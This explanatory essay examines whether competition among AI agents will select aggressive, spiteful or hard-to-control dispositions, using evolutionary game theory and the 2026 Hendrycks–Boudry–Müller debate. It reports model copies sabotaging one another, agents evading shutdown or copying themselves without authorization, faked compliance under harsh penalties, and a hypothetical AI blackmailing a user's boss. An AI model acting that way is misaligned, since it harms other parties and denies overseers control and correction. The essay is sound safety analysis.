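# Are conflict-prone dispositions inevitable in competing AI agents?

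## What a conflict-prone disposition is, and what "inevitable" would mean

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a code editor, a browser or a payment account. Several agents in one environment, each with its own instructions or goals, make up a multi-agent system. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents taking on more tasks in "shared codebases, markets, and other social systems". It calls it plausible that agents will come to deal with one another more often than people do. Agents that share an environment often need the same scarce thing, such as a customer, an hour of computing time, a share of a budget or the final version of a file.

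Some researchers worry that rivalry of this kind will produce agents that are inclined to fight. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) finds it plausible that evolution selected traits such as aggression and vengefulness in humans, and suggests that competition could select the same traits in AI systems. Anthropologists and archaeologists have long studied when human groups fight, so part of this argument can be checked. Checking it requires clear definitions, because "aggressive", "competition", "selection" and "inevitable" each have several meanings, and an argument can shift from one to another unnoticed.

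### Acts, capabilities, goals and dispositions

In one of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language on a shared machine. At first, none knew that the others existed. The copies soon began to sabotage one another's work. The sabotage alone is not enough to show that they were aggressive.

Imagine two agents in that position. The first, a blocker, locks a rival out of the machine because it cannot finish its task while the rival keeps overwriting its files. If the blocker had its own machine, it would never interfere with anyone. The second, a retaliator, strikes back at whoever crosses it, whether on the shared machine, in a price negotiation or in scheduling a meeting, even when this delays its own work. The two may leave identical logs on the shared machine, but only the retaliator has a conflict-prone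 disposition, meaning a lasting tendency that makes an agent more likely to enter or escalate costly conflict across many situations.

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, so fragility must concern what the glass would do if struck. Manley and Wasserman, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), propose that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible C-cases. One thing is more disposed to do M than another if it would do M in a larger proportion of those cases. By this test, an agent that escalates in 17 of 20 varied disputes is more conflict-prone than one that escalates in only one. Critics of the proposal object that it is hard to decide which cases to count and how much weight to give each. Testers of AI agents face the same problem, since twenty disputes over one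 server would not test twenty different kinds of dispute.

The same literature describes two ways behaviour can mislead about dispositions. First, a disposition can be present without showing. A fragile glass inside good packing material does not break when struck, and an aggressive agent with no permission to touch its rivals' files would look harmless. Second, the behaviour can occur without the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if someone who hates styrofoam heard the sound and tore it apart. Similarly, when an agent deletes competitors' work because its operator ordered it to, the damage comes from the order rather than from the agent's own disposition.

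A disposition is different from a capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity, its word for a disposition, as what a system tends to do. For example, a model that can write malware may never use it on another agent. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose text appears in *AI Act Documents*, also separates the two. It lists offensive cyber skills under capabilities and "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems" under propensities.

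Abilities and propensities also need different tests. More ability always improves the chance of success on an ordinary ability test, but too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little. A negotiating agent, for example, can fail by giving everything away or by bullying the other side until it leaves. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero et al., 2026) therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper bound on a scale from −3 to +3, and an agent is expected to do what the item calls for when its level lies between them. The paper applies this method to 28 propensities, including competitiveness (the tendency to prefer relative advantage) and cooperativeness (the tendency to prefer joint outcomes). It treats these two as separate constructs because an agent can be high on both, like a good player in a team sport, or low on both. Competitiveness is therefore a poor proxy for aggression,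 since a competitive agent may try to win by working faster.

None of the 28 is aggression, vengefulness or spite as such. The instruments are also still coarse. When a second language model rated the test items without seeing the intended bounds, it recovered both bounds exactly for 30.5% of them and came within one level on both for 83.2%. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson complains that current evaluations hardly measure how agents tend to behave in groups.

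Agents can come into conflict because of their goals alone, whatever their dispositions. If two companies want the same contract, two perfectly obedient agents will pursue opposed ends. Hammond and colleagues point out that making each agent faithful to its owner does not prevent conflict between owners whose interests diverge. A disposition affects how an agent pursues its goal, so one agent told to win the contract might lower its price, while another might flood the rival's inbox. Hammond and colleagues expect dispositions to affect behavior more when goals are vague and agents are general-purpose, since a loose instruction leaves more of the method to the agent.

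Hammond and colleagues give a broad list of conflict-prone traits that includes aggression, vengefulness, spite toward outsiders, risk-seeking, selfishness, dishonesty and deception. But a dishonest agent may well avoid fights, and the idea is mainly about traits that lead to damaging conflict. Spite is the clearest of these, because a spiteful agent accepts a loss to itself in order to harm another. Retaliation is harder to classify. Hammond and colleagues grant that cooperation often depends on a willingness to punish those who cheat, but they object to vengefulness because it inflicts more damage than such punishment requires.

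### Competition and selection

Competitive pressure is rivalry over something scarce. Selection is the process by which variants that differ in an inherited trait leave different numbers of successors. Either can occur without the other, but much of the worry about AI agents assumes that competitive pressure leads to selection.

Anthropic's researchers ran an experiment in which agents competed but did not reproduce. They asked the agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other means of coordinating. The agents wrote background programs that submitted requests 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. The rivalry was fierce, but because winners left no copies, it could not make a later population pushier than the first.

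In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) describes natural selection without competition for resources. Two strains of bacteria grow in more nutrient broth than they can use. One divides faster, so its share of the population rises, although neither strain deprives the other of anything. Lewontin reduces natural selection to three conditions: variation, heredity and differential reproduction. He stresses that anything in nature that meets these conditions can evolve, from molecules to whole populations.

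A company that runs twenty versions of a purchasing agent can meet all three conditions. The versions show variation if some haggle hard and others accept the first reasonable price. They show heredity if engineers build each new version from the instructions or trained weights of an old one, so that the successors of a hard haggler also haggle hard. Lewontin requires only that successors resemble their predecessors in how well they do, and he counts cultural inheritance as well as genes, so a copied prompt qualifies. Differential reproduction occurs if the company makes more copies of the versions that save it money and retires the rest. If any one condition is missing, the population stops evolving, however hard the agents compete.

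Whether aggression spreads among competing agents, and how fast, depends on the direction and size of its advantage. Suppose that one version in a hundred is aggressive and leaves twice as many copies per round as a peaceful one. The ratio of aggressive to peaceful versions doubles every round, and the aggressive ones are in the majority after seven. With an advantage of 10%, this takes 49 rounds. If customers dislike the aggressive version and it leaves half as many copies as its rivals, it nearly disappears. Selection favours whichever traits lead to more copies in a given environment, whether or not they are aggressive, so the same variants can fare differently in two environments. Lewontin describes an experiment on self-copying RNA molecules in which a mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes in the presence of a chemical inhibitor, against 4.1 minutes for the original type. Without the inhibitor,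 both doubled every minute, and the mutant had no advantage.

The trait must also cause the difference in copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* includes this causal link in the principle of natural selection, so it is not enough for variants to reproduce at different rates. If a belligerent agent spreads because its owner happened to land a large client that month, biologists would call this drift, or change by chance. A belligerent agent might also spread because it is the cheapest to run, in which case buyers are selecting for low cost and the belligerence spreads as a side effect.

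Relative payoffs tend to favor conflict. They measure an agent's result against its rivals' results, so a rival's loss counts as a gain. If an agent gives up 1 unit to destroy 3 units belonging to its only rival, it ends up with 1 unit less but improves its position relative to the rival by 2. The effect weakens with more rivals. When an agent is compared with the average of nine others, harming one of them improves its relative payoff only if that rival loses more than nine times what the agent gives up. Hammond and colleagues name selection on relative performance as one way conflict-prone traits might spread. They also list, among questions that remain largely unanswered, whether agents rewarded this way become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for their absolute results.

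It also matters whether people control the selection. In breeder selection, or domestication, people set the test of success and control the copying, as developers do when they choose which model to release. In ecosystem selection, which some writers call blind or feral evolution, an open environment determines which agents spread, and no person sets the test or controls the copying. The purchasing agents are under breeder selection as long as the company decides which of them to keep. A program that paid for its own servers and copied itself whenever it could afford to would be under ecosystem selection.

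### Violence, feud, war and peace

Intergroup violence is violence by members of one social group against members of another because they belong to it. Small-scale societies have no state and live by hunting and gathering, gardening or herding. Their intergroup violence usually takes the form of raids, in which a few young men ambush one or two victims and then go home. *The evolution of peace* (Glowacki 2024) uses "war" for any lethal aggression between groups, including raids. A feud is the same pattern of violence between lineages or clans that share a language and culture.

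Peace is more than the absence of these things. Glowacki reserves the word for groups that have continuing contact, among whom violence is rare and unexpected, who normally settle disputes without it, and who are not merely afraid of each other. The Copper Inuit of the Arctic, often cited as a peaceful people, had no war because some 500 miles of barren coast separated them from their nearest neighbours. The Semai of Malaysia, another standard example, live among stronger farming peoples, and one Semai told an ethnographer that if they had weapons they would drive the Malays off their land. The Semai may therefore have a disposition to fight that their circumstances suppress, just as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. On Glowacki's definition, peace belongs to a relationship, so a society can be at peace with its eastern neighbours and at war with its western ones. The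 same holds for software agents. If they never fight because each runs on a sealed machine, they lack the contact that peace requires, as the Copper Inuit did.

Ethnography and skeletal remains, the two main kinds of evidence about the human past, provide different information about conflict. Ethnographers who live with a people can record who attacked whom, what reasons they gave and whether anyone had expected it. Those expectations are needed to distinguish peace from a lull in fighting. But ethnographers arrived late, and many of the peoples they describe as peaceful already had more powerful neighbours. Injuries visible on bone provide evidence from long before any written account. An arrowhead lodged in a spine is good evidence of violence, but flesh wounds leave no mark on bone, and a healed skull fracture rarely shows whether the cause was a raider, a relative or a fall. Glowacki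 warns that traces of trade do not prove the absence of war, since people often go on trading with members of a group that theirs is fighting. Researchers have long disputed how much violence the record shows, but on any view, bones and field notes record acts, and a disposition has to be inferred from them.

### Three readings of "inevitable"

Read strictly, "inevitable" means that aggression arises wherever agents compete, regardless of their training, rules or institutions. The only way to avoid aggressive agents would then be to keep agents from competing.

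A weaker claim is that aggression is the default, meaning that it arises unless somebody prevents it. This claim is consistent with any number of peaceful cases, as long as somebody prevented aggression in each one. A population of competing agents that stayed peaceful without anyone working to keep it so would count against the claim.

On the conditional reading, aggression arises only under certain conditions, such as when agents are rewarded for relative performance or when no one can enforce agreements. Hammond and colleagues come closest to this reading. They write that conflict-prone traits "could" be selected in more competitive settings, and they name those settings. On this reading, the useful work is to find the conditions and then work out which of them AI agents will encounter.

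Human evidence matters more for some of these readings than for others. The strict reading covers all competitors, including humans, so one well-documented case of human groups that competed over something scarce, stayed in contact and kept the peace would refute it, at least as a claim about conduct. Someone could still reply that these people had aggressive dispositions and that good institutions held them back. But if institutions can restrain such dispositions, the strict reading is much less alarming.

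A peaceful valley proves much less against the default and conditional readings. What people do by default depends on facts about people. A raider can strike by surprise at little risk to himself, he may win status or captives, and no outside party can inspect or edit his intentions. These facts may not all have counterparts among AI agents. A developer can read an agent's logs, retrain it, or delete every copy of it, and no human group has been open to that kind of correction. Evidence that humans drift into war when nobody stops them, or settle into peace when trade is good, applies to agents only to the extent that the conditions behind it do too.

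## The view that competition will select aggressive AI agents

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) is the best-known case that evolution will turn AI agents against people. Its author, Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection will shape AI whatever developers intend and will tend to make the most influential agents selfish. Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, gave a similar warning in *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026. Hammond and colleagues make the weaker claim, more directly relevant to conflict, that competition could select for aggression, vengefulness and spite in certain settings.

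### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Armies, companies and private users will want different agents, and people will copy the cheaper or more accurate ones more often. New agents will resemble earlier ones even when engineers train a model from scratch, because the engineers will reuse designs and data that worked before. Hendrycks treats this as settled and the strength of selection as the open question. He expects selection to be strong if agents adapt quickly, if there are many kinds of them, and if companies or countries compete hard.

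People choose which AI agents to copy and could choose the well-behaved ones, but Hendrycks argues that competition determines most of these choices. A company that turns down a faster but less transparent agent falls behind a company that accepts it. He cites the history of AI as evidence. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, in which a system learns from data, because it performed better, although its reasoning is much harder to follow. Hendrycks therefore sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection, because when breeders must select for competitiveness to stay in business, competition in effect determines what they breed.

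This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that competition will select aggressive agents, since customers who want a capable agent may not want an aggressive one.

Hendrycks's next premise is that selection usually favors selfishness, meaning behavior that spreads an individual's own information, often at others' expense. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would lose out to the killers' genes. Selection can favor such behavior without any malice in the lions, and the same would be true of AI agents. Hendrycks imagines two agents, one easy to switch off and the other so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. Operators will more often get rid of the first, so agents like the second will become more common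 even if no agent wants to survive.

A business that can steal trade secrets without getting caught has an advantage over one that would never steal them. If people judge agents by results and cannot see how the agents got them, they will copy some that cheated. Hendrycks concludes that AIs could come to behave like an invasive species, displacing humans and making them a second-class species.

### Why the usual routes to cooperation might not protect people

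Evolution has also produced a great deal of kindness. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that failed to feed, and people often make sacrifices to help strangers. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for such behavior and argues that the mechanisms they describe are unlikely to protect humans from AIs.

One explanation for cooperation is reciprocity. Individuals help those who can return the favor, or they help to earn a good reputation. This works only if the other side has something to offer. Hendrycks notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, and highly capable AIs might have as little to gain from cooperating with people.

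Kin selection favors helping relatives because they carry copies of the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the helper and *r* is their relatedness. Between a person and an AI, *r* is close to zero, so kin selection would not favor AIs that help people, even if the benefit to people were huge. Hendrycks remarks that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

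Group selection can favor cooperation when cooperative groups outcompete selfish ones. But this would protect people only if groups of AIs and humans outcompeted groups of AIs alone, which requires the humans to contribute something. Group selection also makes rivalry between groups fiercer. Chimpanzees, for example, are often generous within their own troop and vicious toward other troops.

Finally, smarter agents might discover that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks replies that this would protect us only if moral truths exist, reason can find them, they are good for humans, and AIs that know them act on them. A utilitarian AI, for instance, might decide to replace people with beings that feel more pleasure while using less space and energy.

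He has more hope for measures that people would have to build. These include better training incentives, an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of agents that would act against any agent trying to dominate the rest. He models the coalition on human groups that unite against would-be tyrants. It would fail if one agent became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be a disaster if the coalition turned on humans.

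Most of this concerns how AIs would treat people. The same mechanisms often favor cooperation when Hendrycks applies them to how AIs would treat one another. He grants that reciprocity could develop within a community of AIs, and he expects kin selection to make them favor their own kind. Two copies of one model have a relatedness of 1, so by Hamilton's rule selection favors helping whenever it benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. But he also warns that evolutionary arms races could leave "AIs locked in perpetual conflict". Both predictions could be right if agents cooperated within a lineage and fought other lineages, much as chimpanzee troops do. Kinship would not guarantee peace within a lineage, however, since the three agents that sabotaged one another in Anthropic's experiment were copies of the same model.

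### Breeders, ecosystems and escape

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the term evolvable AI for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, and expect the ecosystem kind to be much more dangerous. Drawing on biology and decades of experiments with digital evolution, they argue that even very simple replicators reliably evolve to cheat, exploit and deceive others when nobody controls the copying. This does not require high intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, points out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having any intelligence.

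Breeding is safer, but they doubt that breeders will stay in control. Farmers have mostly selected for traits such as milk yield, which do not help animals escape human control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may make a system better at deceiving the people who are supposed to control it.

Hammond and colleagues also note that developers, consumers and regulators all influence which models people use, ban or copy. A laboratory might select carefully for good conduct, but its selection would be only one of many if thousands of customers then modified the model and each kept whichever version earned the most.

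Imperfect control also selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics and pesticides have selected for resistant bacteria and insects. Suppose that a million copies of an agent are running, that 10 of them have an inherited ability to evade shutdown, and that a shutdown order removes 99.9% of the rest. About 1,000 ordinary copies and 10 evaders survive, so the evaders' share rises from 0.001% to about 1%. If the survivors multiply back to a million in the same proportions, an equally effective second shutdown leaves a population that is about 91% evaders. This happens only if the survivors repopulate the system. If the operators restarted from a clean archived copy, the evaders would leave no successors, which is why Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute and centralized.

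The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, nevertheless agree that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can test only an agent's behavior, and such tests easily miss rare catastrophic failures. An agent that fails disastrously once in a million tasks has about a 1% chance of failing that way in 10,000 tests. They also cite work in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and models exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say they could let AI pass from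 the breeder scenario into the ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between the two scenarios useful but say that regulators will struggle to apply it without measurable thresholds.

AI evolution could also be fast, because agents can pass on what they have learned and improve by design rather than by chance mutation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares ordinary natural selection with a process in which agents generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. In the paper's model, the second process adapts faster when learning is effective enough. But if the agents evaluate the variants against the wrong target, generating more variants leads them to the wrong behavior sooner. For example, a company that measured its sales agents by deals won and ignored complaints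 could quickly end up with agents that bully customers.

Still, an agent that evades shutdown is not necessarily hostile to other agents, just as bacteria that resist penicillin do not necessarily attack their neighbors. Müller and colleagues give reasons to expect agents that are hard to control, but these reasons are not enough to show that such agents would fight one another.

### When selection favors fighting

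Hammond and colleagues say selection might favor conflict-prone traits in two settings. In the first, agents have fundamentally opposed objectives, such as when several need to control the same limited resource. In the second, agents' success depends on how well they do relative to their rivals. Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when their success depends on what others do, provides a simple model of each setting.

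The standard model of a contest over a resource is the Hawk-Dove game, which grew out of work on animal conflict by John Maynard Smith and George Price in the early 1970s. Two individuals meet at random and want the same prize, worth *V*. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove shares the prize with another dove but retreats from a hawk. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning *V* or suffering an injury that costs *C*, so each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize and the dove gets nothing, while two doves get *V*/2 each. If *p* is the share of hawks in the population, the average payoffs are:

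- Hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*
- Dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

These are equal when *p* = *V*/*C*. If *V* is 4 and *C* is 10, this happens when hawks make up 40% of the population, and hawks and doves both average 1.2. If hawks rise to 50%, they meet each other more often and average only 0.5, against 1 for doves, so their share falls. If they drop to 20%, they average 2.6 against 1.6, so their share rises. The 40% mix is therefore stable, even though everyone would get 2 in a population of only doves.

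Hawks take over when the harm from an injury, *C*, is less than the value of the prize, *V*. If *V* is 4 and *C* is 3, a hawk averages 0.5 against another hawk, while a dove gets nothing against a hawk. Hawks also do better than doves against doves, so selection removes the doves completely, and everyone averages 0.5 instead of the 2 they would get if all were doves. Selection also removes the doves when *C* equals *V*, because hawks and doves then do equally well against hawks, but hawks still do better against doves.

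The result for AI agents thus depends heavily on how much a fight harms them. An agent that its operator can restore from a backup in seconds may lose very little, which would favor hawks. If customers abandon agents that get into public disputes, the loss from a fight could exceed the value of almost any prize. The 40% figure could mean that four agents in ten always fight, or that every agent fights in four disputes out of ten. The amount of fighting would be the same, but an evaluator testing agents one at a time would find very different dispositions in the two cases.

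Adding a strategy that game theorists call "bourgeois" can eliminate the fighting. A bourgeois player fights if it got to the resource first and retreats if it came second. Suppose each individual comes first half the time. With *V* at 4 and *C* at 10, bourgeois players average 2 against one another and never fight, because one of them always retreats. A hawk that enters this population gets 4 when it comes first and an average of −3 when it comes second, so it averages 0.5. A dove averages 1. Selection therefore keeps both out, even though every individual is acting in its own interest. The strategy works only if both sides can tell who came first, which may be easy with a timestamped lock on a file and much harder with a disputed customer.

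### Spite and relative payoffs

Where relative payoffs count, an agent can also gain by hurting a rival when no prize is at stake. If it pays *c* to inflict a loss of *h* on one of its *N* − 1 rivals, its own score falls by *c* and the average score of the others falls by *h*/(*N* − 1), so its lead over that average changes by *h*/(*N* − 1) − *c*. For the earlier example of an attack that costs 1 and destroys 3, this gives:

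| Agents in the comparison (*N*) | Change in the attacker's lead |
|---|---|
| 2 | +2 |
| 3 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.25 |
| 10 | −0.67 |

The attack leaves the attacker better off with two or three agents, no better or worse off with four, and worse off with more. Other agents also benefit when a rival is harmed, but only the attacker gives something up to harm it.

One argument for this view draws on the economist Mark Schaffer, who showed in the late 1980s that spite, or harming others at a loss to oneself, can be evolutionarily stable in a small population. If there is room for only a fixed number of agents, each can enlarge its share by doing better or by making others do worse. In a large population, harming one rival hardly changes how well rivals do on average. Spite should therefore be a greater danger when two or three agents compete for one contract than when thousands compete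 in an open market.

Winner-take-all selection, in which a developer copies only the top scorer, can reward sabotage even among many agents, but mainly when the attacker is close to the top and picks the right target. Suppose there are ten agents, one with a score of 11, one with 10 and eight with 5. If the agent in second place gives up 1 point to lower the leader's score by 3, it finishes with 9 and the leader with 8. The developer then copies the attacker, even though its lead over the average of the others has fallen by 0.67, as in the table. If it had attacked an agent with 5 instead, it would have lost 1 point and stayed in second place. Selection on absolute scores would reward neither attack, unless the attacker gained something else from it.

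Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, recommend selecting models on absolute performance for this reason. They define spite more narrowly than this report has so far, as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences, and describe a second way that selection could produce it. An agent that others know will fight no matter how much it stands to lose may get its way without fighting. In the Hawk-Dove game with *V* at 4 and *C* at 10, an agent that knows its opponent will play hawk does better to retreat and get 0 than to fight and average −3. The hawk therefore gets 4 per encounter as long as the other side recognizes its taste for fighting and can back down. When two such hawks meet, they fight and both average −3.

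In a 2000 paper that Hammond and colleagues cite, the economist Alex Possajennikov analyzed which preferences evolution would favor in this kind of situation. Spiteful preferences can be stable in games where one side backs off when the other pushes harder. Altruistic preferences can be stable instead when effort by one side encourages effort by the other, as it might between partners on a joint project.

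Vengefulness could also survive training if the threat of massive retaliation keeps every agent cooperating, because no agent ever has to carry out the threat. Macé and colleagues point out that training then never penalizes the threat for being excessive. Developers may discover the vengefulness only when something goes wrong after release.

### From "selfish" to "aggressive"

Hendrycks's argument would need another premise to show that selfish agents will be aggressive. His definition of selfishness covers a chatbot so charming that users protest when its maker retires it, and a program that automates a task and leaves people jobless, but neither has attacked anyone. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, describes selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. AIs could have many such traits without ever fighting one another.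 Hendrycks writes that selfishness can work through cooperation as well as competition, though he expects AIs to compete with humans by default.

The Price equation, which he relies on, also leaves open whether competition will select aggressive agents. It describes how the average level of a trait changes in an evolving population. If successors inherit the trait unchanged, the change in the average equals Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*, where *z* is an agent's level of the trait, *w* is the number of successors it leaves and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Average aggression increases if more aggressive agents leave more successors and decreases if they leave fewer. The equation holds in both cases, so which one applies is an empirical question.

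Soon after the paper appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen made a broader version of this complaint in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He said Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80%, and asked why he had offered no formal model when evolutionary biology and economics have so many. Cowen wanted a model to assume that people will, at least at first, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, and that few people want to hire ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to assume that people can influence AIs' behavior through contracts and incentives, as they do with employees, and stop investing in AIs that shirk.

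Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, have since built a model that includes something close to the first assumption. Some AI agents spend part of their resources on helping people, while others spend everything on copying themselves. Helping leaves fewer resources for copying, and its general benefits go to every lineage, including those that do nothing. Selection can still favor lineages that do some helping, because agents in one lineage share the same technology and a single fault can disable many of them at once. If people then restore the agents that helped them, helping works as a kind of insurance.

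The result changes with the parameters. If people are too poor at telling helpful agents from selfish ones, selection favors no helping at all. The same happens if AIs become good enough at restoring themselves, even when people's judgment is perfect. Growing numbers of AIs can also spread limited human support too thinly. People may also stop telling the agents apart, since doing so takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Even where some helping survives, it may be too little to prevent the human population from declining. The pessimistic outcome Hendrycks describes is therefore possible in the model, but so are more hopeful ones. The model does not show whether competing agents would fight each other, because its selfish agents only neglect or harm people and never choose whether to attack other agents.

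*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models restraint more directly, by giving agents a choice between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. A lineage whose copies always put the task first dies out the first time conduct is rewarded, so it has only about an 11% chance of lasting ten generations. In the similar set-up of *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a lineage grows fastest when its behavior matches these odds, so 80% of its copies would pursue the task and 20% would follow the rule. Occasional severe punishment thus preserves some restraint in the population without removing the rule-breakers.

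Harsher punishment does not necessarily help. In Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AIs, agents still benefit from selfish behavior when penalties are weak, but very strong penalties can make it more beneficial to fake compliance or evade control. Moderate penalties can produce real compliance, but this compliance gradually erodes after people lift the restrictions, unless they continue to favor the agents that help them.

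## The view that AI agents are bred to be docile

In Lo and Zhao's models, people's favor is one of several pressures on AI agents. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think it is the main one. In *The Selfish Machine* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), they compare AI development to dog breeding. Owners usually kill a dog that attacks people, or at least keep it from breeding, and over many generations this has made most dogs meek and obedient. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet selection has made them nearly the opposite of selfish.

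Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, which dog breeding also meets. But the selfish and domineering traits he predicts are typical of blind selection, in which nobody picks the parents. This difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread, though it hardly matters for deciding whether a population is evolving.

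### Darwinian spaces

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. He placed populations in an abstract space according to features such as how accurately offspring copy their parents, how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck, and whether small changes in a trait make small differences to success. In the clearest cases of natural selection, copying is accurate but imperfect, and small improvements add up. Marginal cases include most computer viruses, which spread without mutating, and empires, which grow at their neighbors' expense but have nothing that clearly counts as offspring.

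Boudry and Friederich place AI some way from the clearest cases of natural selection. Most animals inherit traits only from their parents, while AI companies also borrow from competitors, so AI lineages mix. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once. Above all, people with some foresight decide which variants to produce and which to keep. They consider the choice of what to keep more important, since a breeder can get the desired animal even from random mutations.

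Borrowing between lineages of AI agents is a weak reason to expect docility. Bacteria also pass genes between lineages, and antibiotic resistance often spreads that way. If one company's agent found a profitable way to sabotage rivals, borrowing could spread the method to other companies sooner. The case for docility therefore depends mostly on what the people choosing the agents want.

AI systems have so far been domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release, whereas house cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. In an essay version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry adds that companies rush to correct chatbots that encourage suicide or urge journalists to leave their spouses. Some customers complain that the corrected models are boring.

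Dogs still bite, and cattle still kick when someone tries to slaughter them, because breeding has not removed every instinct they inherited from their wild ancestors. AI has no wild ancestors, and Boudry thinks developers should aim for systems without any self-preservation. But language models learn from human writing, which Boudry uses to explain why they sometimes produce deceptive text. That writing is also full of threats and revenge, so a model could pick up aggressive behavior from it without ever having competed to survive. Developers would then have to train that behavior out.

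### Selection for usefulness

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen reaches a similar conclusion from the origin of values. An organism needs a continual supply of food and energy to survive, and natural selection eliminates those that choose badly. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Heylighen explains how organisms evolved internal signals that reject bad choices in advance. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Heylighen calls these signals "vicarious selectors", a term from Donald Campbell, because they stand in for natural selection. He traces much of what people value, including safety and fairness, to these signals.

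He explains the desire to dominate in the same way. Animals that competed for scarce resources evolved a drive to take as much as they could and keep it from others. In humans, he argues, the same drive leads to wars and coups. An AI system has never had to feed itself, and if its power fails, the data center's staff have to restore it. People keep AI systems that serve their purposes, so Heylighen sees nothing in the selection or training of AI that would produce a desire for power. He worries more about sycophancy, because chatbots that agree with whatever users believe have encouraged psychosis or suicide in some users.

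*Instrumental succession* draws a similar contrast between evolved humans and engineered AIs, but it is about how agency could still pass gradually from people to AI.

Even if Heylighen is right about drives, agents can fight without a drive to dominate. The three copies of a model that sabotaged one another in Anthropic's experiment each had only a routine programming job to finish. Heylighen himself suggests that an AI trying to save its user from being fired might look for incriminating evidence about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. That AI would be very useful to the user but would harm the boss. Heylighen expects guardrails, which train a model to refuse unethical actions, to prevent obvious cases like this one. If they do, they will have prevented harm that selection for usefulness did not.

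### The 2026 exchange

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think comparing AI agents with domestic animals gives false comfort. Boudry answered them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and then in a shorter commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026 together with their reply.

Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues objecting that his argument assumes central control over copying. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it, and users, hobbyists and competitors all help decide which versions spread. They think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that most domestication worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without any plan, and dogs developed in many directions because their owners wanted different things. He therefore thinks many selectors make it less likely that AIs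 will all become selfish.

Müller and colleagues also point out that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then keep the versions that best hold users' attention, and criminals may keep those best at attacking. Boudry agrees that this can do harm but still counts it as breeding. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and he blames that on human intentions rather than blind evolution.

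He has a point about remedies, because governments can regulate or fine a breeder. But variety is only partly reassuring, because if breeders take AI in many directions, some will breed aggressive agents that everyone else's agents will have to deal with. Darwin also described an intermediate case, unconscious selection, in which people change a breed by keeping their favorite animals without meaning to change it. The company in the earlier example, which counts deals and ignores complaints, is selecting unconsciously, since nobody there intends to produce bullying agents.

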